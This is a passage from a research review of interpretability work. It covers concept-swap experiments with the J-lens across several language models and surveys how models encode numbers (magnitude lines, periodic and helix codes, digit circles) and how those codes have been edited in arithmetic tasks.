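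Wang and Reid then tried a third formula, which replaces h · v_s in the projection transfer with its absolute value so that the edit can never move the activation away from the target. This made the models much better at naming the new concept. On Nemotron, the target was among the five most likely next tokens in all 621 trials, compared with 130 under the exchange.

It didn't reliably help the models use the concept. If the prompt asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", but the models often said "Newton". So a high success rate on a naming task, such as Claude's 88% when it had to name the thing it was thinking of, is weak evidence that the same edit would change the answer to a question about that thing.

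### France, China and the Germany control

*JLence*, one person's reproduction on a Mac, tests whether a swap affects only the concept it is supposed to replace. It swaps France for China in the middle layers of several Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. One edit changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, as on Claude. On Gemma-2-9b, the edit changed the capital from "Paris" (probability 0.45) to "Beijing" (0.42) and the language from "French" (0.63) to "Mandarin" (0.64).

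The author then applied the same France-to-China edit to a prompt about Germany's capital. An edit specific to France should leave "Berlin" in place.

| Model | Continent of France | Capital of Germany, same edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Europe" 0.70 → "Asia" 0.70 | "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Europe" 0.88 → "Asia" 0.90 | "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9b | "Europe" → "Asia" 0.96 | "Berlin" 0.58 → "Beijing" 0.72 |

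The control passed on the 7B model but failed on both the smaller and the larger one. On Gemma-2-9b, the edit behaved more like "European country to China" than "France to China". The swap formula can produce this result. If the France and Germany vectors overlap, an activation about Germany has a sizeable coordinate on the France vector, and the swap moves that amount to the China vector.

This limits what the successful country swaps in the main experiment show. A trial there counts as a success if the model gives the target country's answer, whether or not the same edit would also have changed the answer for a third country. So the 42 successes on Claude show that the model can use the new country's vector across several facts, but not that the source vector is specific to one country. *JLence* tested only one pair of countries, so its results don't show how common the problem is.

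Another of Anthropic's results did not reproduce in *JLence* at all. On Claude, swapping Spanish for French changed answers about the language but not the language the model wrote in. On these smaller models, the same kind of swap also made the model continue the passage in French. On Gemma-2-9b, removing a fixed set of 40 lens directions cut multi-step reasoning by 36%, about as much as removing random directions (32%). On the Qwen models, *JLence* instead removed the directions most active in each input, and the models could still reason.

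*JLence* suggests that small models use these directions for everything. But Wang and Reid found that the choice of directions made a clear difference in Ouro, which has only 2.6 billion parameters. Removing the ten lens directions that best fitted each activation left none of 42 correct answers intact, while removing ten random lens directions left 37. So the way *JLence* chose its directions may matter as much as the size of its models.

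### Why noise matters more for edits than for reading

Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for a public review of its work. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also reproduced the J-lens findings on Qwen3.6-27B, using a lens averaged over just 25 passages. Nanda found the evidence for a shared working memory convincing, especially the swaps of unstated concepts, but regards the J-lens as only an approximate way to access it. A concept may not match any token, and even when it does, averaging over ordinary text gives a noisy vector.

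Nanda expects this noise to harm edits more than readings. Suppose, for example, that the model stores a concept along direction u with strength 10, and the lens vector is 0.8u + 0.6e, where e is an unrelated direction at right angles to u. Reading the activation with this vector gives 8 instead of 10, which is often still high enough to put the right word near the top of the list.

Removing the concept works less well. Subtracting 8 times the lens vector leaves 3.6u − 4.8e, so over a third of the concept remains and the edit adds a disturbance of size 4.8. Subtracting 12.5 times the lens vector would remove the concept, but the disturbance would grow to 7.5. A stronger edit therefore also adds more error. A swap could fail, on number words or anything else, because the vector was too rough, even if the model has a shared vector for the concept.

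In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, swapping an unstated concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the model looks up the answer from the concept. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the concept. For those prompts, the vectors for the concept and the answer may simply overlap.

Qwen has no single token for 21, so it has no J-lens vector for 21 either. Anthropic's swap of 21 for 63 therefore can't be repeated directly on Qwen. Nanda thinks models without these tokens probably still have a direction for a number like twenty-two.

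Reading with the J-lens has mostly worked on other models, though not on the smallest. *J-Space* (2026) reports that when the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b was given a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24. With the older logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

An amateur researcher got the opposite result on GPT-2, a much older model. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting the next five tokens.

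The researcher first suspected that 30 sequences were too few for the fit, but using 150 gave the same outcome. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. The researcher's remaining explanations are that the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, as earlier work had found, and that both models are small, with at most 355 million parameters.

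*JLence* offers some support for the size explanation. The logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle of the 1.5B model but did worse than the J-lens on the 7B model. None of the GPT-2 tests involved unstated concepts or swaps, so they aren't direct evidence about the four categories.

### Does the averaging favour some kinds of concept?

Two mathematical analyses try to explain what the J-lens selects. The first, by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treats it as a forecast. Let h be an activation and y the average of the final vectors at its own and later positions. If activations followed a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best-fitting linear prediction of y from h:

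E[ ∂y / ∂h ] = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from normally distributed, because a few entries are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this causes an error, and they found that in Qwen3-8B the error shrinks towards the last layers. They think the error is one reason J-lens lists are unreadable in a model's early layers.

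They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to its own output, which predicts the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

Ostrow and colleagues theorise that the J-lens favours large effects that stay consistent across positions and texts. They tested this on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they controlled how long a hidden variable persisted and how its effect varied. The lens ranked the variables largely as predicted, with long-lasting and consistent ones first. They also propose variants of the lens that pick out effects which change from one token to the next, but they tested these only on the artificial sequences.

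A preference for steady effects might well favour countries over numbers. An article about France is likely to go on mentioning French people, places and institutions, whereas the "five" in "five eggs" may matter for only the next few words. Neither analysis compared these categories, but Yan and colleagues have a relevant result. They counted the places in Qwen3-8B, by layer and position, where an unstated intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens. They then rebuilt the lens from different position pairs:

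| Position pairs used | Several-step arithmetic | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Strongest 10% | 18.3 | 15.8 |
| All except each position's effect on its own output | 6.2 | 16.8 |

Leaving out each position's effect on its own output halved the count for arithmetic but barely changed it for multi-hop questions. The lens seems to have found the arithmetic intermediates largely through their effect on the next token. If so, averaging in many later positions would dilute a number's vector more than a country's or an animal's. These results come from one model and a lens built from 200 examples, and the test involved reading concepts rather than swapping them.

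The theory of Ostrow and colleagues suggests a way for this to spoil a swap. Each token's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions that survive the averaging:

v_y = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · γ(y)) rᵢ

Here rᵢ is a direction in the activation, uᵢ is the direction of its average effect on the final vector, σᵢ is the strength of that effect, and γ(y) is the token's unembedding row. If the effects that separate "five" from "six" vary between texts, they get small weights, while effects common to all number words keep larger ones. The vectors for "five" and "six" would then be similar, and swapping them would mostly exchange what the two words have in common. The high overlap between number words in Ouro fits this explanation, but the month vectors overlap just as much, and a third of the month swaps still worked.

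## How do models encode the value of a number?

Five is close to six in size, but five is odd and six is even. Five also shares its last digit with 15 and its first digit with 500. Researchers have found traces of all these relationships in language models' activations. They describe a line on which numbers are ordered by size, circles that record remainders, a separate code for each decimal digit, a direction for odd and even, and a similarity between numbers as strings of characters. Some papers treat these as competing answers, but an activation can hold several codes at once because it has thousands of entries.

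### How near is 3 to 7 and to 13?

A periodic component is a pair of coordinates that places the number n on a circle:

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

T is the period. Adding T to n makes one full turn around the circle, so the position depends only on the remainder after dividing n by T. With a period of 10, the position encodes the last digit, so 3 and 13 are both at (−0.31, 0.95), while 7 is at (−0.31, −0.95). With a period of 2, the position encodes parity, with even numbers at (1, 0) and odd numbers, such as 3, 7 and 13, at (−1, 0).

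The table gives the distances between the three numbers under several codes. Each row has its own units, so distances can only be compared within a row.

| Code | 3 to 7 | 3 to 13 | 7 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.85 | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| Circle with period 10 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Circle with period 5 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Circle with period 2 (parity) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
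| Edits to the string of digits | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On both an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one, 3 is nearer to 7 than to 13. But 7 is closer to 3 on the evenly spaced line and closer to 13 on the logarithmic one. Distance on a logarithmic line depends on the ratio between two numbers, and 13 is less than twice 7, while 7 is more than twice 3.

Now suppose, as an invented example, that an activation contains a logarithmic line and a circle with period 10:

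h(n) = s · ln(n) · m + cos(2πn/10) · a + sin(2πn/10) · b

Here m, a and b are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and s sets the strength of the line. Together the line and the circle make a helix, a shape that researchers have found in models doing addition. Which numbers are near each other depends on which coordinates a task uses. If a later layer reads only the m coordinate, it gets the size of the number, so 3 is nearer to 7 than to 13. A layer that reads a and b gets the last digit, which is the same for 3 and 13.

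The answer also depends on how researchers measure. With s = 1, the overall distance from 3 is 1.47 to 13 and 2.08 to 7, so 13 is closer. With s = 5, the distances are 7.33 and 4.64, so 7 is closer, even though the activation contains the same information in both cases. A method based on overall distance mostly detects whichever code is largest, while a probe can pick out a small one. This difference explains several of the disagreements below.

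### The magnitude line

People's sense of quantity is roughly logarithmic, so telling 10 from 20 is about as easy as telling 100 from 200. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same logarithmic scale in six language models. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and batches of forty numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. A prompt looked like "12=12, 1003=1003, 95=95, 104=", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last equals sign. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which these activations varied most.

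They checked whether the numbers lay in order along this direction (a score of 1 means perfect order) and compared each gap between successive powers of ten with the gap before it. A ratio of 10 means the scale is linear, a ratio of 1 means it is logarithmic, and a ratio below 1 means it is compressed even more than a logarithmic scale. They repeated this with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the numbers' true values to choose the direction. The table shows the results for each model and method at the layer where the method fitted best.

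| Model | Order, PCA | Gap ratio, PCA | Gap ratio, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The choice of method affects the result at least as much as the choice of model. PLS finds the direction that best matches the numbers' values, which biases the spacing towards being even. The Mistral figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction of greatest variation in the activations barely orders the numbers, but PLS found another direction that orders them well, at 0.93.

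Larger numbers take more tokens, so the line might partly reflect length. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the PCA test with random letter strings of matching lengths. The strings were much less orderly than numbers in Llama-2 and GPT-2, but they reached 0.89 in Pythia and Mistral, not far below the numbers. Length could therefore explain much of the ordering in those two models.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between whole activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, in sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity". Nearly all of these numbers are single tokens in Llama-3-8B, so differences in token count are less of a concern for that model. At the layers with the best fit, differences between logarithms accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, while plain differences accounted for only 14–32%. The logarithm fitted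 better in all 16 upper layers of both Llama and Mistral. An earlier study had concluded from linear probes that models encode values linearly. Cacioli argues that both results can hold, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, which is enough for a linear probe to work.

Cacioli also tried to determine whether size or digits matter more. The logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the structure in the distances, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15%. The number of digits separates 9 from 10 but not 13 from 17, so it doesn't measure the effect of the digits themselves. All 17 of the tested numbers above nine end in zero, except 15 itself, and such a set can hardly reveal a code for the last digit. Cacioli planned to check for periodic structure if the logarithm fitted badly, but it fitted well, so the check was never run. The results are good evidence for a compressed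 line, but they aren't evidence against digit codes or periodic codes.

The logarithmic pattern was also strongest where the magnitude direction seemed to affect the model's comparisons of quantities least. At layer 23 of Llama, where the pattern was strongest, pushing the activation along this direction changed the comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing along a random direction. At layer 5 the ratio was about four, but the shift was still less than three percentage points. Cacioli fitted the direction to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted as well, and the later layers may use one of those.

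How well a single direction works also depends on the text. The 2026 paper *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a linear probe on Mistral-7B that predicted the logarithm of a number almost perfectly, whether the number was in decimal or scientific notation. On numbers in real scientific papers, the same kind of probe accounted for only 51% of the variation, with a typical error of 19%. One suggested reason is that numbers play many roles in such papers and the model encodes their size in a different subspace for each role.

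### Remainders and the sum of 15 and 93

A magnitude line with an error of 19% is too imprecise for exact arithmetic. In 2024, Zhou, Fu and colleagues showed how periodic components can supply the missing precision in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then measured how much each part of the model raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

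For "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, these contributions formed waves. A wave with period 2 raised the scores of all even numbers, a wave with period 10 raised the scores of 98, 108 and 118, and waves with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Short waves alone can't separate 108 from 118, and long waves are too flat to separate 108 from 107, but the sum of the five largest waves peaked at 108.

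The researchers then filtered out either the short periods (about ten or less) or the long ones. The table shows the accuracy after each filter.

| Periods removed | From attention | From multilayer perceptrons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long periods from the multilayer perceptrons made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. With the short periods removed from attention instead, its errors were smaller than 6. This is strong evidence that codes can coexist, because the model needed both a rough size and an exact remainder to get the answer right, and losing each caused a different kind of error.

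The embeddings of number tokens, the vectors a model starts from before its first layer, also contain waves. Zhou and colleagues found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A peak alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has a usable code for the remainder.

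A small example shows why. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Each odd number is one step above the even number before it, so the positions contain a regular pattern with period 2. But the even numbers are spread over positions 0, 1 and 2, and the odd numbers over 1, 2 and 3, so the groups overlap and no cut-off on the line separates them.

Fu and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit on a transformer, and 95 and 78 on a newer recurrent design. On an LSTM, an older recurrent design, it stayed at chance for both, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Probes were near-perfect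 for periods 2, 5 and 10 on existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so the peaks in those models do not just reflect word counts.

### One digit at a time

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) first looked at the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, the error was usually an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Its mistakes in comparing numbers also suggest that it represents digits separately. When picking the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, the model was wrong 6% of the time when they differed in the units digit, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. If it had compared positions on a number line, 121 and 122 should have been much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221.

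They then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the numbers up to 2,000. Each probe read one digit of the number from a circle with ten positions, and the researchers joined the digits to recover the whole number. On numbers not used to train the probes, this method got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In other bases, the same method was mostly right less than 20% of the time, except in base 5, where it reached 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral. A single circle with a position for every number up to 2,000 worked less than 1% of the time. The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, since the two models gave similar results even though Mistral has one token per digit and Llama has a token for every number up to 999.

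To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the number's activation at layer 3. Negating an activation's coordinates on a digit's circle moves it half a turn, which should change that digit by 5, so editing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave the intended number in 15% of trials for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units. About half the answers were close, for example with the edited digit off by one. An edit along a linear value direction produced the exact target less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the edit missed its exact target at least 85% of the time, so it does not capture everything the model uses. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also encode numbers in other ways.

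The single large circle failed, but a model could encode size quite well and still fail that test. With 2,000 positions on the circle, the probe has to place a number to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for ten positions. Levy and Geva give a related reason why separate digits would be useful. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a magnitude line but is too small to change any single digit.

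*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) got the opposite result on whole values. Its probe combined many waves with different periods instead of using one circle. The probe identified numbers between 0 and 999 from their embeddings with near-perfect accuracy in most models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, including numbers it had not seen in training. Linear and logarithmic probes did worse on the same embeddings.

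Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested an improved probe at every layer of six models, on numbers in ordinary text, with accuracy mostly over 90%. The relative simplicity of embeddings therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. In a small Llama model, a probe trained at one layer generally worked at the others, except the first and last. Levy and Geva also studied Llama 3 models, so the kind of probe seems to account for most of the conflict between the two results. Many waves together can specify a value that no single wave gives precisely, as in the sum of 15 and 93.

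The digit circles and the waves may be the same structure. A true tens-digit circle would put all the numbers from 10 to 19 at one point, then jump to the next point at 20. A smooth wave with period 100 would spread these ten numbers over 32 degrees. After a suitable rotation, they would all still be within 18 degrees of the position for "1", so a digit probe would read them correctly. This follows from the geometry, but Levy and Geva did not test it. Smooth waves should cause more misreadings at the ends of each ten, such as 19 and 20, so the pattern of errors could distinguish them from true digit circles.

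Some evidence also suggests that models use these waves. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong and moved the activations towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors with the best settings for each layer. But waves in the embeddings are not necessary for good arithmetic. OLMo 2 32B showed little of the pattern, and Kadlčík and colleagues could not read its numbers well with their probe, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

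### Numbers as strings

Marjieh and colleagues found that context changed how strongly models' similarity ratings depended on the numbers' size and on the edit distance between their strings. When the prompt labelled the numbers as integers, distance in size accounted for 65% of the variation and string edit distance for 16%. When it labelled them as strings, the figures were 41% and 31%. An unfamiliar notation had a larger effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, size accounted for 78% and string edit distance for 11% in ordinary decimal notation, but the figures were 34% and 37% in base 4.

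The researchers also found both kinds of similarity inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one probe at layer 25 to predict the difference in size between two numbers and another to predict the number of string edits between them. The size probe's output correlated at 0.92 with the difference in size and at 0.39 with string edits. The string probe separated the two measures less well, correlating at 0.65 with string edits and 0.53 with the difference in size. Numbers with similar strings also tend to be similar in size, so these correlations alone don't show how far the model mixes the two.

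Comparing numbers as strings of digits can lead a model to the wrong decision. In one test, a model had to choose between test tubes containing a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. The 791 tube is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such problems, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

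Digit circles would produce this mistake. Between 785 and 685, only the hundreds digit changes, by one step, so the combined distance on the three circles is 0.62. Between 785 and 791, the tens digit changes by one step and the units digit by four, so the distance is 2.00. A model that compared numbers on these circles without giving more weight to the hundreds would choose 685. So the model may not need a separate code for string similarity. The two explanations differ in principle, because 685 and 285 are both one edit away from 785, but on the hundreds circle 6 is much nearer to 7 than 2 is. The test-tube problems can't separate them, since the wrong answer's first digit was always one lower than the target's.

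A similar bias appears in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that, even in recent models, similarity between these vectors follows shared characters more closely than numerical distance. Embedding models are a different kind of system from chatbots, so this result is only weak evidence about how a chatbot adds.

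### The same number in different tasks

A number's activation also depends on how the sentence uses it. Hu and colleagues placed the numbers one to nine in sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, addition, multiplication, parity, primality, and the number before or after another. They wrote five sentences for each task and recorded the activation at the number, three quarters of the way through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math.

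For each task in Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found the directions that accounted for most of the variation. These directions usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another task. The overlap was highest, at 36–42%, between the tasks about the next and the previous number. However, canonical correlation analysis, which searches for matching combinations of coordinates, typically found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between tasks. They conclude that each task has its own subspace, but that linear maps convert one into another.

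Both can be true because two tasks can encode numbers in the same pattern along different directions. Suppose a number has the coordinates (x, y, 0, 0) in a sentence about quantity and (0, 0, x, y) in a comparison. The two codes share no directions, so their overlap is zero, but moving the first two coordinates to the last two places converts the first code exactly into the second. An edit that changed three into five in the quantity sentence would alter only the first two coordinates, so it would not affect the comparison. If number words in the swap experiments behaved like this, no single vector for "five" would work across all four functions, even though each function had a well-ordered code for numbers.

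The evidence for separate subspaces has some weaknesses. The tasks used different sentences, so part of the variation within each task comes from wording, which would reduce the overlap even if the models encoded the numbers the same way in every task. The high correlations may also be partly luck, because the technique can find good matches by chance when it has only nine numbers in five sentences. Hu and colleagues also made a stricter and more convincing comparison, which allowed only shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 after they shuffled the numbers, so the arrangement of the numbers does seem to carry over from one task to another. The researchers didn't edit any activations, so we don't know whether the models depend on these subspaces.

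Compression also varied between tasks. On a logarithmic line, 1 and 2 are further apart than 8 and 9. BERT showed this pattern in every task where Hu and colleagues looked for it. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about a greater number or the next number, but not about a smaller number or the previous one. Averaging over tasks could therefore make a model's number line look more uniformly logarithmic than it is.

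In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction for odd and even was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, so the two were almost independent. The direction for prime and composite numbers was at 68.8 degrees to the direction for size. The choice of numbers explains at least part of this difference. The odd numbers from one to nine average 5, and so do the even ones, so size cancels when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so subtracting these leaves some size. The smaller angle may therefore be due more to the choice of numbers than to how the model represents primes.

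### Numerals and number words

Nearly all of this evidence concerns numerals, whereas the failed swaps in the main experiment involved words. Some of the codes seem to carry over to words. Levy and Geva found signs that their digit probes, trained only on numerals, also worked on numbers written as words. Hu and colleagues found nearly parallel layouts for numerals and words. If the layouts were exactly parallel, the step from "three" to "five" would be the same vector as the step from "3" to "5", and the same edit would work for both.

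Štefánik and colleagues tested number words more directly, though on a very small scale. They fitted their wave probe to nine of the words from "one" to "ten" and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every word. Depending on the model, the probe identified 5 to 8 of the ten correctly. In every model, it identified 11 of 12 months and 6 of 7 weekdays. It missed only January and Monday, which the researchers attributed to a blind spot in the probe. The probe had even fewer weekdays than number words to learn from, so a shortage of examples can't explain why it did worse on number words.

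Štefánik and colleagues also found that a general-purpose lens can miss numbers that are present. They used the tuned lens, which, like the J-lens, turns a middle layer's activation into scores for vocabulary tokens. They tested whether the activation at the last token of a multi-token number still encoded the previous token. Their wave probe recovered the previous token 99% of the time, but the tuned lens recovered it only about 50% of the time. This test used long numerals and a different lens, so it doesn't explain the failed swaps, but it shows that a low score from a vocabulary lens is poor evidence that a number is missing.

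## Can a number be changed inside a model by editing the right part of its code?

Researchers have changed operands, answers and running counts inside language models, with success rates of up to 86%. These edits usually changed several coordinates of the number's code together, in directions found by studying numbers. The experiments show that numbers in general can be edited, but none of them used the number-word prompts from Anthropic's 192 trials, so we don't know whether a better edit would work on those prompts.

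### Replacing an operand with a formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 81%, 77% and 98% of the sums right. They then replaced a number's activation with the output of a formula. If the model still added correctly, the formula must have captured most of what the model uses.

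Their formula combines a line with four circles, which they call a generalised helix. An operand a has the code

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

and the predicted activation is h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ. The matrix C has one column for each of the nine terms, giving the term's direction and strength in the activation. To find C, the researchers reduced the activations to their 100 largest principal components and used linear regression. They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because these stood out in GPT-J's activations, and 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. One term does no work, since sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number, so the helix really has eight dimensions.

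To test the fit, the researchers ran a sum such as 17 + 35, then another with a different first number, such as 62 + 35. In the second run, they replaced the activation at 62 with the formula's output for 17 and measured how much the model's score for 52, the correct answer to the first sum, rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation for 17 and with using other fits of about the same size. The table gives each method's result at its best layer in GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of sums.

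| What replaced the operand's activation | Rise in the score of the intended answer |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. It also beat the first nine principal components, which are the nine directions that capture the most variation, so some of the largest differences between numbers' activations matter little for addition. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect. One fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. Erasing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as erasing the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses these directions, although a rise in score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's count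 of changed answers.

The helix did nearly as well as the real activation on subtraction (7.05 against 7.45). It did worse than the principal components on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), integer division and a simple equation. The model may therefore use other information about the number in those tasks, which an edit designed for addition could miss.

### From two operands to an answer

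Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating the circles, as one might add hours on a clock. To add 17 and 35, for example, each unit on the circle with period 10 is 36°, so after removing full turns, 17 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position for a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 17 is at 61.2° and 35 is at 126°. These add up to 187.2°, the position for 52.

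In GPT-J's 28 layers, the process has four steps:

1. The activations at the two operands encode them as helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. (A head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention component.)
3. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
4. Those in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

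The evidence for the third step is that a nine-term helix for a + b matched the effect of the last token's activation very well, at some layers better than 27 principal components did. But the researchers couldn't find the operation that adds the angles. They suspect the model uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may also use other methods.

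Adding numbers by their positions on a line alone, though simpler, requires great precision. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 that accounted for 99.7% of the variation along it, then added numbers by adding their positions. This method got fewer than 20% of sums under 100 right, while GPT-J itself got over 80%. In 74% of the cases where GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10, which means the last digit was right and the coarser part of the code had failed.

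### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. They studied Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most correct answers. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a multilayer perceptron computes.

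Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, for example, or when the answer has a particular remainder. No single pattern picks out 158, but 158 gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

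They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other sums. In another test, they switched off neurons for each sum based on the rules that its operands and answer satisfied. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. These results show that the neurons matter for the sums they respond to. However, people devised the rules, and a neuron counted as matching a rule if the overlap was more than 60%.

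The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because individual neurons may use the helix to carry out the narrow rules. A neuron that responds to even operands is using the circle with period 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 3 could be using the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and these approximations preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

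Researchers disagree about whether the model first builds a code for the answer or just adds up many separate contributions to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for such a code in GPT-J, but their evidence is weakest for Llama, the model family that Nikankin and colleagues focus on. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that a model could use the clock method alongside other methods.

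Either way, an edit to an operand should work if it changes everything that the later neurons use as input. Changing only one circle would leave some neurons responding to the old number, which may be partly why Levy and Geva's edits to a single digit circle gave the intended number in only 10–15% of trials.

### Swapping the answer to a sum

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) edited the answer instead of an operand. Its experiments used Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99. Some problems were typed, and others appeared only in an image.

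Instead of assuming a helix, they let an optimisation procedure called distributed alignment search find the directions. It takes two problems, such as 17 + 14 and 17 + 35, and copies part of the second activation into the first:

h′ = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The columns of R are k perpendicular directions. The procedure adjusts them until copying the coordinates along them, with the rest of the activation left unchanged, changes the answer from 31 to 52. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains that the usual score for this method is the share of edited runs in which the model gives the answer that the new value implies. Juan and colleagues required the model to write the whole number correctly.

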